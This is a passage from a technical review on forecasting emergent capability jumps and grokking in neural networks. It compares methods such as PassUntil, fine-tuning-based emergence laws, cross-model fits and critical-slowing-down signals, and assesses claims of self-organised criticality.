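| Understanding dates, series 2 | 0.35% | +9.0% | +1.7% |
| Naming films from emojis, series 2 | 0.26% | −8.7% | +19.3% |

The abstract highlights an error of 0.05%, which is the best of these eight results. The extrapolation is also short, since the largest model has 1.6 times as many parameters as the next largest and used about 2.6 times as much computation. The largest model still failed on about 94% or more of its attempts, so the experiment tested predictions along the plateau, not across the jump.

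Hu and colleagues tried eight tasks in which a model must pick up an unusual pattern from examples in its prompt. On five, success grew faster with model size than the formula allows. The other three had too few usable measurements. They fitted curves to these tasks afterwards and say they cannot yet predict performance on them.

One proposed explanation is that a model may contain two circuits for the same task, one of which improves faster with size. Suppose circuit A succeeds 1% of the time at 1 billion parameters, 2.5% at 10 billion and 5% at 100 billion, while circuit B succeeds 0.001%, 1% and 16% of the time at the same sizes. A forecaster who sees only models up to 10 billion parameters would mostly be measuring A and expect about 5% at 100 billion, when the true rate is at least 16%. The evidence for this explanation is weak, because it rests on a formula that fits the data more closely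 but has more adjustable constants.

PassUntil also requires a task on which guessing almost never works. On a question with four options, guessing succeeds 25% of the time, which would hide any small improvement.

### Fine-tuning small models

*Predicting Emergent Capabilities by Finetuning* (Snell, Wallace and colleagues, 2024) describes another way to get a signal from models that score at chance, by fine-tuning them on the task. With fine-tuning, performance began to rise in weaker models, those with a higher pretraining loss, than it did with prompting alone. More fine-tuning data shifted this starting point to still weaker models. A forecaster can measure the shift for several amounts of data, then extrapolate to almost none to estimate where performance will begin to rise with prompting alone.

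They describe performance as a flat line that bends upwards at a loss of E, the point of emergence:

performance = A × max(E − L, 0) + B.

Here L is the pretraining loss, A the slope after the bend and B the performance before it. The bend depends on the number of fine-tuning examples, D, through

E(D) = k(log D)^α + C,

with k, α and C fitted to the data. For the forecast, D is set to the number of examples in an ordinary prompt. Suppose the bend is at a loss of 2.3 after fine-tuning on 10,000 examples and at 2.2 after 1,000. If α is 1, each tenfold reduction in data lowers it by another 0.1, so with ten examples in the prompt it would be at 2.0.

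Snell and colleagues fitted the law to checkpoints of OpenLLaMA, a public language model, with 3 billion parameters. They checked the predictions against versions with 7 and 13 billion. On all four tasks, the predicted bend was within 0.1 nats of the true one. (A nat is the unit of loss when the logarithms are natural, and a fall of 0.1 nats raises the typical probability of the right token by about 10%.)

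They then removed the later checkpoints to find out how early the forecast would still have worked. For the earliest successful fit, the table shows how much more computation the first model past the bend had used than the best model in the fit.

| Task | How far ahead, in training computation |
|---|---|
| MMLU | 4.3 times |
| GSM8K (mathematics problems) | 3.9 times |
| CoLA (judging whether sentences are grammatical) | 2.3 times |
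| CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) | 1.9 times |

Forecasts from still earlier checkpoints failed. On GSM8K, one failure fell between two successes, though it only just missed the 0.1-nat limit. Snell and colleagues point out that OpenAI had predicted performance from models that used a thousandth of the computation, but on tasks where the smaller models had already started to improve. The test was pseudo-prospective, because the larger OpenLLaMA models already existed and the comparison that favoured this form of the law used the same four tasks.

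They made one forecast beyond existing models. On APPS, a set of difficult programming problems, the LLaMA 2 models solved at most 0.16% of the problems, even with 70 billion parameters. They used the law to predict that the bend would occur about 0.15 nats beyond the largest model, which they estimated would take 325 billion parameters, with a range of 250 to 500 billion. They had no larger LLaMA 2 model on which to check this. If 0.15 nats corresponds to 4.6 times as many parameters, then at the same rate an error of 0.1 nats would change the predicted model size by a factor of almost three.

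### Fits across public models

Ruan and colleagues combined the scores of 77 public models from 21 families instead of training new ones. Three numbers per model captured about 97% of the variation across eight standard benchmarks, and the first, a kind of general ability, captured nearly 80%. For a new task, they fit an S-shaped curve that predicts a model's score from these three numbers.

They tested this on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent, including unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. For these two, they fitted the curve to 47 models trained with no more computation than the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA 2, and predicted the scores of 30 others, the largest of which used 75 times as much. For the other two, which were arithmetic tasks, they lowered the limit to a quarter of that amount because too many of the weaker models already had nearly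 perfect scores. With so many models plotted, the apparent jumps became steep but smooth curves, and the predictions were much more accurate than those based on computation alone.

They also published their fitted curves in May 2024 and checked them four months later on 20 newer models. They report that the predictions held, including for the 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1. This is the closest to a prospective test among the tests of these four methods.

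However, the curve takes a model's own benchmark scores as input, so someone has to train and test the model before the curve can predict how it will do on a harder or more expensive test. Ruan and colleagues used this method to predict GPT-4's results as an agent (a system that carries out tasks over many steps) from models that scored more than 10 percentage points lower. Forecasting a model's results before training would first require predicting its benchmark scores from the planned computation. Within a model family, these scores rise fairly regularly with computation, but predicting them adds error.

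### When the random seed matters

Comparisons across sizes usually include only one training run per size. The addition experiment in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* used 200 runs per size, training small transformers on numbers of up to 35 digits and testing them on 40-digit numbers. As size increased, the most common score jumped from low to high, but the share of successful runs and the average score among those runs mostly rose gradually.

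Successful runs first appeared abruptly, at three layers or two attention heads per layer, but most runs at those sizes still failed. The smallest network that can learn the task is therefore smaller than the smallest one that usually learns it, and distinguishing them requires more than one run per size.

Suppose the probability that a training run succeeds is 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90% at five increasing model sizes. With one run at each size, there is a 57% chance of seeing one clean jump from failure to success, and the jump could fall between any two neighbouring sizes. In most other cases, a larger model would fail where a smaller one had succeeded. A forecaster would do better to predict the probability of success, but measuring it takes many runs. If one run in ten succeeds, it takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of at least one success.

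Training large models this many times is too expensive, so the researchers approximated it with Qwen2.5, a published language model. They reset its last attention layer and output layer to random values, then continued training on a mixture of news and MMLU questions. They repeated this 80 times for each mixture, with new random values each time. When MMLU questions made up 5% of the mixture, most copies of the 0.5-billion-parameter model scored close to zero because they did not answer in the required format. At 10%, the copies split into one group near zero and another at or above 25%, the score expected from guessing. Above 20%, all of them scored about 25% or better. All copies of the 1.5-billion-parameter model reached that level with only 10% MMLU questions.

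The loss on the MMLU answers also split into separate groups, but the overall training loss formed a single smooth cluster. This is a problem for forecasts based on a loss threshold, since the distribution of training loss does not indicate that runs will split. However, the restarted models shared most of their parameters, and much of the split involved differences in answer format, so models trained from scratch may vary more or less.

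Chance does not always matter less in larger networks. In an experiment on turning statements into questions, the training examples fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler wrong one. Most networks with three layers scored around 70% on sentences that distinguish the rules. With six layers, most scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they had learned the wrong rule and applied it consistently.

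### A transition that moves with the size of the task

*A Percolation Model of Emergence* (Lubana, Kawaguchi and colleagues, 2024) predicts how the timing of a jump changes when the task gets larger and the model stays the same. The timing is measured in training steps, and each step uses new examples, so the number of steps also measures the amount of data.

Researchers trained a transformer on an artificial language with 900 entities, such as "man" or "telephone", and 18,000 properties, divided into ten classes. An entity can have only the properties of its own class, and the training data include about 15% of the valid pairs. The model learned the grammar in about 100 steps and which verbs go with which entities at around step 1,000. Its performance on descriptive properties stayed low until about step 10,000, then climbed to 30% or 35%, more than it could have achieved by memorising the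 pairs it had seen.

The theory treats every entity and property as a point and every pair in the data as a line between two points. Suppose the model has read that a man is tall, that a lawyer is tall and that a man is stoic. A path then leads from "lawyer" through "tall" and "man" to "stoic", so the model could infer that a lawyer can be stoic. With few lines, the points form many small islands and the model can infer little. When the number of lines passes roughly

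√(number of entities × number of properties),

one connected cluster begins to spread across a large part of the graph. Physicists call this percolation, and it is a continuous transition that sharpens as the graph grows. For this language, the threshold is about 4,000 of the 16.2 million conceivable pairs. Four times as many properties would double it.

When Lubana and colleagues increased the number of descriptive properties, the jump came later, and they report that the theory predicts how the transition point shifts. The change did not affect how the model learned grammar and verbs, which suggests that the larger graph caused the delay, rather than a general slowdown.

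The theory predicts how the time of the jump changes with the size of the task better than it predicts the time itself. By step 10,000, the model had read 10,000 batches of sentences, probably far more than it needed to encounter 4,000 different pairs. A network presumably has to see a pair several times to learn it, and the formula doesn't account for this. A forecaster could measure the time of the jump on a small version of the task and scale that time up for a larger one. But the researchers knew the language's graph because they had designed the language, and nobody knows the corresponding graph for most abilities that a model learns from ordinary text.

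### Abilities that nobody has tested for

All four methods for forecasting across models start with a named ability and a test for it. They also need some models that already show a signal, even if it appears only after thousands of attempts or after fine-tuning.

| Method | What it needs besides a test | Furthest extrapolation checked | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold (Du and colleagues) | Models that have already crossed the threshold | None | No forecast scored |
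| PassUntil (Hu and colleagues) | Answers that are easy to check and hard to guess | 2.6 times the computation | 0.05% to 21% of the actual success rate |
| Fine-tuning (Snell and colleagues) | Training examples for the task | 1.9 to 4.3 times the computation, depending on the task | Up to 0.1 nats in the position of the bend |
| Fits across models (Ruan and colleagues) | Scores of many weaker models, and the new model's standard benchmark scores | At least 75 times the computation, with the new model already trained | Much lower than for predictions from computation alone |

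An ability that nobody has thought of has no test questions, no fine-tuning examples and no scores from weaker models, so there is nothing to extrapolate. Emergent misalignment was such a case until researchers discovered it in 2025.

The pretraining loss covers everything in the training text, including skills that nobody has named, but it averages over too many tokens to show when a model learns one of them. Suppose a skill affects one token in 100,000, and learning it lowers the loss on those tokens from 5 to 1. The average loss then falls by only 0.00004, too little to distinguish from ordinary fluctuations.

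Lubana and colleagues suggest a partial remedy for cases where several tasks improve at the same moment. Researchers can look for a structure that all the tasks depend on, such as the grammar of the artificial language, and build a test for it. In a later training run, they could use the test to anticipate changes in other abilities that use the same structure, including some without a test of their own. The test would not help with an ability that depends on a structure researchers have not identified.

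## Whether a general theory of criticality is possible

Nanda and colleagues could explain grokking on one task, but they had no general theory of criticality to predict when it would happen. Such a theory would have to predict sudden changes in networks where nobody has yet observed one, on tasks whose solutions nobody knows.

### What the theory would have to supply

Forecasting a sudden change requires knowing the threshold, how far the system is from it, and how fast the system is approaching it. Iron, for example, becomes magnetic when it cools to about 770 °C, so a piece at 900 °C that cools by 10 °C a minute will become magnetic in 13 minutes. For an unfamiliar alloy, a forecaster would also need a rule for calculating the threshold from the composition. Physicists usually measure such thresholds instead of deriving them, so forecasts for neural networks shouldn't be held to a higher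 standard than physicists can meet.

| Requirement | Closest result so far | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| An order parameter that researchers can define before they know the solution | Spectral entropy (Truong and colleagues) | Its value at the jump changes with the task |
| A control parameter | Amount of data, weight decay | Both usually stay fixed during a run |
| A threshold derived from theory, not fitted to earlier jumps | Mean-field threshold for two-layer networks (Rubin and colleagues) | A version for ordinary training on a finite dataset |
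| A rate of approach | Shrinkage of the weight norm, growth of modes in linear networks | A correction that nobody can derive; real networks have no fixed modes |
| A rule for other tasks, architectures and sizes | A boundary in modular addition at which the curves for different moduli cross | Any second task |

Derived thresholds also exist outside grokking. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) studies a simplified substitute for ordinary training that selects features layer by layer. A feature emerges once there are enough examples that random fluctuations among the candidate features no longer hide it. Researchers can estimate this number from the spectrum of a kernel, a table of similarities between examples. On the CIFAR-10 photographs, individual features appeared near the predicted numbers of examples. The theory therefore derives a threshold from data without a list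 of the concepts to be learned, but it predicts how many examples a feature needs, not the training step at which it will appear.

*Toward a Physics of Deep Learning and Brains* (2025) derives a critical value of 1 for the scaled variance of a network's starting weights. Below this value, signals fade as they pass through the layers. Networks with 300 layers of 300 neurons began to learn handwritten digits when the scaled variance started near 1, and the range of workable values was larger in networks with more neurons per layer. The scaled variance is therefore a control parameter with a calculated threshold, but it predicts whether a network can be trained, not when its accuracy will jump.

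### Critical slowing down

Ecologists and climate scientists use a warning signal called critical slowing down, which does not depend on the details of the system. When a stable state is about to disappear, the forces that pull the system back to it weaken, so the system recovers more and more slowly from small disturbances.

Suppose a system keeps a fraction φ of each disturbance from one step to the next and receives a new random disturbance ε with variance 1:

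x(t+1) = φx(t) + ε(t).

Once the variance V has settled, it satisfies V = φ²V + 1, so

V = 1/(1 − φ²).

| Fraction kept, φ | Steps to lose half of a disturbance | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.3 |
| 0.9 | 6.6 | 5.3 |
| 0.99 | 69 | 50 |

As φ approaches 1, the variance of x grows without limit, and successive values become more strongly correlated because their correlation is φ. An observer can measure the variance and the correlation from the record of x alone, without knowing which state comes next.

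The way the variance grows also indicates where the transition lies. *Detecting and forecasting tipping points from sample variance alone* (Masuda, 2026) uses results for the standard bifurcations, the simplest ways a stable state can disappear or lose its stability. Near a saddle-node bifurcation, where a stable state merges with an unstable one and both vanish, the variance is proportional to d^(−1/2), where d is the distance of the control parameter from its critical value. For the other common types (transcritical, pitchfork and Hopf), it is proportional to d^(−1).

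The forecast depends heavily on the type of bifurcation. Suppose the variance V doubles from 1 to 2 as the control parameter rises from 0 to 3. In a saddle-node bifurcation, 1/V² falls linearly from 1 to 0.25 and reaches zero at 4, which is the predicted transition. For the other types, 1/V falls linearly from 1 to 0.5, so the same measurements predict a transition at 6.

Masuda's method fits a power law and a straight line to the measured variances, and raises an alarm when the power law fits much better three times in a row. In one simulation of a system with two stable states, the alarm came at a control parameter of 2.70. The method predicted a transition at 3.19, and the true transition without noise was at 3.08. The method detected the coming transition in all 100 simulations, but the predictions made at the earliest alarms were much too low. Masuda calls the timing accuracy limited,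 even though each variance came from 100 measurements of a system that had settled.

Sevinchan, Roesch and colleagues (2026) write in *In-context learning to predict critical transitions in dynamical systems* that the usual signals require a system close to equilibrium, statistics that are stable over time, a long enough record and a simple kind of bifurcation. The signals can fail when noise pushes a system out of a stable state, because the state has not become less stable beforehand. They can also fail when conditions change too fast for the system to follow.

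### Whether training meets the conditions

The weight norm is the most plausible slow control in a typical grokking run, because nobody changes a setting and the norm drifts down while the rest of the network adjusts. The memorised solution might lose its stability when the norm reaches some critical value. But when Truong and colleagues held the norm fixed, their networks grokked at every value they tried. This suggests that the memorised solution was already unstable at all those norms, with no critical value at which recovery would slow down.

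A plateau near a saddle fails the conditions more clearly. In the two-layer linear network, the amount learned, u, grows at the rate 2s/τ while it is small. With s and τ both equal to 1, a small disturbance to u doubles about every 0.35 time units, from the first step until shortly before the jump. The disturbance never decays, so there is no recovery to slow down. The variance between runs would still rise along the plateau, and an observer could mistake this for a sign of an approaching bifurcation. The growth rate would be a better basis for a forecast.

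Early training may be too unstable for the method. *New Evidence of the Two-Phase Learning Dynamics of Neural Networks* (2025) describes experiments in which researchers copied a network during training, slightly changed the copy's parameters and continued training both. When they made the change early in training, the two networks ended up behaving clearly differently. Later in training, the dynamics were no longer chaotic in this way. Critical slowing down is therefore more likely to apply to late jumps such as grokking than to early changes.

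The noise causes further problems. Runs that use the whole dataset at each step have no mini-batch noise whose variance could grow. With mini-batches, the noise changes as the network learns. Masuda points out that gradually increasing noise can produce a strong upward trend in variance even when no transition is approaching, which is a false alarm. In their review, *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics*, Huang and Deng (2026) add that the noise in training differs between directions and depends on the parameters and the data, so the run need not have an equilibrium description.

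Unlike ecologists, researchers training a neural network can copy it, disturb the copy by a known amount and measure how quickly the two come back together. This would measure φ directly, without relying on natural noise.

### A direct test in a very small network

*From Objectives to What Models Learn* (2026), a preprint, tests both critical slowing down and the response to a small push. It covers a simple two-factor model and a network with eight inputs and a single neuron, both trained without noise. The theory behind the test, named after the physicist Lev Landau, describes the system by one coordinate q and a free energy, which in its simplest form is

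F = (r/2)q² + (g/4)q⁴.

If r is positive, the system rests at q = 0 and a disturbance decays at the rate r. As r approaches zero, recovery slows and the response to a small push, 1/r, becomes very large. If r is negative, the system settles at q = √(−r/g), where disturbances decay at the rate −2r.

In the second case, with r = −1, raising g from 1 to 100 shrinks q from 1 to 0.1, but the recovery rate stays at 2. A feature can therefore fade almost completely without critical slowing down, and forecasters who rely on that signal could miss it. The preprint distinguishes this gradual fading from a loss of stability.

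A researcher who records only the network's output could miss a real transition. In the small network, one measure of the output is proportional to q² near the transition, and its response to a push can stay finite even as the response of q becomes infinite. In a large network, finding the right direction to measure would be difficult. The experiments also vary the strength of a control rather than the training time, so they test whether slowing down occurs near a boundary, not whether it warns of a jump during a run.

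Other reports of critical fluctuations come from peaks that appear at the jump. In their study of reinforcement learning, Hu and colleagues found that the accuracy on individual problems rose steeply while its variance peaked, and took this as a sign of a continuous transition. But the variance of right-or-wrong answers is p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. It is zero at 0% and 100% and largest at 50%, so any rise from 0% to 100% produces a peak, however gradual the rise is. Salah and Yevick (2025), in *Tracing the Path to Grokking*, propose forecasting grokking from how much the test accuracy varies when neurons are randomly switched off. This variance has a local maximum during grokking, when the jump is already under way.

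### Why universality would help

Universality means that physically different systems can behave the same way near a transition. Close to a continuous transition, the exponents depend on only a few features, such as the number of dimensions and the symmetry of the order parameter, and not on microscopic details. For example, water and carbon dioxide have the same exponents at their critical points, where the difference between liquid and gas disappears.

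If jumps in training fell into such classes, researchers could measure an exponent on modular addition and use it on a task whose solution they don't know. In the example with the doubling variance, the exponent determines whether the predicted transition is at 4 or 6. But researchers would still have to find the threshold for each task, by calculation or from measurements during the plateau, because universality would not provide it. Carbon dioxide and water share exponents, but their critical temperatures are 31 °C and 374 °C. Universality in this sense is also a property of continuous transitions, and it is still unsettled whether grokking is one.

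Goltsev and Dorogovtsev (2026), in *Early warning signals for phase transitions in networks*, give an example of what a class can provide, using percolation, the formation or loss of a giant connected cluster. They choose some points at random as observers and count how many points the observers can reach. Near the transition, each additional observer makes many more points reachable, which serves as the warning. In several kinds of network, this increase follows the exponents of Landau's theory. The method doesn't need a map of the clusters, so researchers could try it on the artificial language of Lubana and colleagues, whose graph is known. For ordinary text, nobody knows what the points and links are.

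There is little evidence of shared exponents in training. *Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* reports lead-time exponents of 1.18 for SCAN and 1.27 for modular arithmetic and treats them as consistent, but its definition of lead time already pushes such exponents above 1. In the solvable models of Žunkovič and Ilievski, the exponent changes with the dimension of the data, so even one mechanism can produce many exponents.

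Some regularities that networks share would also not help a forecaster. Huang and Deng describe the spectrum of the loss's curvature in trained networks as a broad bulk near zero with a few large outliers. The bulk has universal features, whereas the outliers carry the structure that the network has learned. Since a jump involves new structure, the bulk may be the least informative part of the spectrum for predicting one.

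### The claim that grokking is self-organised criticality

Bak and colleagues introduced self-organised criticality in 1987 with a model of a sandpile. Falling grains steepen the pile and avalanches flatten it, so without anyone adjusting a control parameter, the pile stays near the slope at which one more grain can set off an avalanche of almost any size. If training worked like this, a theory of its sudden changes would not need a control parameter either.

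Avalanches of many sizes are not enough to show self-organisation. *Writing as a Self-Organized Critical Process* (2026), which applies the idea to writing, also requires evidence that the system's own dynamics regulate its distance from the critical state. The system should tend to return to that state after something moves it away.

In April 2026, the physicist Ping Wang claimed in a single-author preprint, *Grokking as Dimensional Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, that grokking shows self-organised criticality. The networks learned XOR, which outputs 1 when exactly one of two inputs is 1. They came in eight sizes, from 81 to 2,001 parameters, and Wang trained each size with six random seeds.

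The avalanches do not occur in training itself. Wang places the gradient of each parameter at a point in a randomly generated graph. Every point whose gradient is among the largest tenth passes 30% of it to its neighbours, which may push them over the threshold too. This continues for at most 20 rounds, and the size of the avalanche is the number of times that points pass something on. Across networks with N parameters, the largest avalanche grows as

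s_max ∝ N^D.

D was about 0.90 before the jump and 1.20 after it. Doubling the number of parameters therefore made the largest avalanche 1.87 times as large before the jump and 2.30 times as large afterwards. Random gradients gave a D of 0.99. The method almost guarantees a value near 1, because the threshold always activates a tenth of the parameters, and doubling the parameters doubles the number of starting points.

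Several features of the experiment weaken the claim. XOR has only four possible inputs, and the networks trained on all of them. As Wang acknowledges, this left no test set and so no delayed generalisation. The preprint also describes direct power-law fits as unreliable, because the avalanches of each network cover too narrow a range of sizes. Most importantly, D passes through 1 and settles at 1.20, whereas a self-organised critical system would stay near its critical value. Nothing in the experiment shows D returning to 1 after a disturbance.

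A companion preprint, *Dimensional Criticality at Grokking Across MLPs and Transformers* (Wang, 2026), covers real grokking. Transformers with 6,635 to 115,003 parameters learned addition modulo 59 from 80% of the table. This time D fell, from 1.12 before grokking to 0.92 after. Wang interprets the opposite directions of change as a sign that D = 1 attracts both systems. But any quantity that starts on one side of 1 and ends on the other has to cross it, so the crossing is not evidence of attraction. D was already 0.89 ± 0.03 at the moment of grokking, so the crossing does not coincide exactly with the jump.

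In the XOR experiments, the avalanche procedure also altered the gradients used in training. The companion preprint includes a control in which the procedure leaves the gradients unchanged. On modular addition, D differed between the two versions by up to 0.14 near the transition. That is more than the distance from 1 to either 1.12 or 0.92, so there is some doubt about whether the crossing is real.

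Even a solid result would be hard to use for a forecast. D is the slope of a line fitted across networks of several sizes, so it can't be calculated from a single run. The crossing is visible only after Wang aligns the runs by when each one grokked. The reported early warning comes from comparing runs that grokked with runs that did not. At epoch 100, D was about 1.02 in the first group and 1.75 in the second. But grokking times ranged from epoch 29 to epoch 3,000 across model sizes, so some networks may already have grokked by then. The groups also contain different mixtures of sizes, which alone could change D.

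A simpler finding has better support. In the XOR networks, the inequality between large and small parameters rose by about 25% for about 50 epochs. Across 1,000 seeds, the peak came within 10 epochs of the jump. The peak reliably marks the jump but does not come early enough to predict it. Neither preprint settles the universality class, and Wang notes that two tasks are too few to establish a shared critical state.

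### Other proposals for a unified account

In *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems*, Truong (2026) proposes a common framework for learning and for the chemistry that preceded life. The framework describes a system by its rate of entropy production and the negative logarithm of the probability of each state. It has two candidate order parameters. The first is the share of incoming data that an adversary must corrupt to hide a real change in the data's source. This share is proportional to 1/log M, where M is the number of basic elements in the system's representation, so raising M from 100 to 10,000 halves it. The second measures how strongly a system's model of itself affects its behaviour.

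Neither quantity gives the time of a jump. The framework also assumes constant noise and a stationary distribution, but many grokking runs have no noise, and a network on a plateau has not reached a stationary distribution. Truong does not claim universality beyond the stated regimes and says that whether the assumed regime occurs in a given application is an empirical question. For the proofs, Truong refers to companion preprints.

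*Phase transitions reveal hierarchical structure in deep neural networks* (Ersoy, Cardozo Licha and Wiesner, 2025) attributes transitions to saddle points in the loss. In networks trained on handwritten digits, the researchers found that saddles induced transitions between models that distinguished different sets of digits. Several kinds of jump could plausibly share this geometry, but their timing also depends on where the network starts and how fast it moves.

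*Statistical physics of deep learning* (2025) calculates many phase transitions in networks with several layers, as the weights of different layers become learnable. The paper states that its theory restricts the type of neuron when there are two or more hidden layers, assumes that a network of the same kind generated the data, and describes only Bayesian learning. It leaves the dynamics of training, which a forecaster needs, to later work.

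An indicator could be general even if no theory explains it. Howe reports that Hennick and Corlouer applied spectral indicators, including a kind of heat capacity, to four types of transition but gave no lead times or false-alarm rates. Howe's own spectral indicator, which needed no labelled data, failed when retested on new runs. That failure is a good reason to be cautious about general indicators whose predictions nobody has scored.

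### The case against a general theory, and the replies

One argument against a general theory is that jumps have different causes. Grokking on modular addition involves a slow cleanup of memorised components, learning sparse parity involves the growth of a faint signal, and a trapped network may need chance fluctuations to escape. A single network trained on one dataset may also go through different kinds of transition. *Self-organized learning emerges from coherent coupling of critical neurons* claims a continuous transition early in training on handwritten digits and a first-order one in the final stage. Huang and Deng conclude that for the change from lazy to rich training, both the order parameter and whether a sharp transition exists depend on the model.

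The best reply is that forecasting does not require a single mechanism. Masuda's method covers very different systems with two exponents. Sevinchan and colleagues trained a forecasting model on simulated systems with only three types of bifurcation. It detected approaching transitions earlier and more accurately than the standard signals across 14 systems from climate science, engineering and biology. None of the 14 was a neural network in training, but the result shows that a short list of classes can cover a wide range of cases. For neural network training, the list might look like this.

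| Kind of jump | What happens during the plateau | What the forecast needs |
|---|---|---|
| Growth from a small start | A hidden quantity grows by a constant factor per step | Its present size, its growth rate and the size at which accuracy improves |
| Growth in which several factors reinforce one another | The growth rate itself increases | The same, and the number of factors |
| Slow contraction | The weight norm shrinks | The rate of shrinkage and the level at which the network generalises |
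| Loss of stability | Recovery from disturbances slows down | The type of bifurcation and the speed of the control parameter |
| Chance escape | Little or no steady change | The mean waiting time, which gives only a distribution |

The difficulty is recognising the class before the jump. Suppose a hidden quantity has grown from 1 to 2 between times 0 and 0.5. If it doubles at a constant rate, it will reach 100 at time 3.3. If it follows the law for sparse parity with three relevant inputs, it will reach 100 at time 0.99. At time 0.25, the quantity would be 1.41 under the first law and 1.33 under the second. A measurement error of a few per cent could therefore make the forecast wrong by a factor of three, though later measurements would quickly distinguish the laws. Chance escape should be easier to recognise. A researcher can copy a network during its plateau and train the copies on different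 random batches. If the spread in the copies' waits before jumping is about as large as the average wait, chance is probably the cause.

Another argument against a general theory is that the relevant quantities depend on the task. The key frequencies have no meaning outside modular arithmetic, and the entropy at which networks grok differs between addition and permutations. But physical thresholds also differ between materials, and a theory only has to relate thresholds to measurable properties. *Neural Low-Degree Filtering* and the work of Rawal and DeWeese both take such properties directly from the data.

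This reply is weakest on tasks such as sparse parity, where Rawal and DeWeese's measure is zero. Still, training time on these tasks depends mainly on how many inputs matter, not on which ones. A theory could therefore predict the time from a coarse description of the task, without knowing its solution. Researchers would need a way to estimate that description that takes little compute and works for a task they do not understand, and nobody has one for language.

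Some jumps may also be random in a way that no measurement can remove. That would limit how precisely they can be forecast, but a theory could still give the distribution of their timing. Physicists cannot predict when a radioactive atom will decay, but they know its half-life accurately. Ersoy and Wiesner derive testable predictions for jumps that happen by chance escape. Deeper networks should take longer to jump, and a task with several learnable features should be learned in at most that many separate stages.

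There is also little evidence that most jumps are so random, since their timing in sparse parity and modular addition is too regular for a single chance escape. Howe reports forecasts that distinguish between training runs that differ only in their random seed, which a formula based on the settings cannot do. However, these results come from small models and have not yet been independently confirmed.

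These arguments are stronger against a single universal formula than against a list of classes. To test such a list convincingly, researchers would need to choose a task that wasn't used to build it, assign a run to a class using measurements from its plateau, and commit to a forecast before the jump. No published study appears to have done this.
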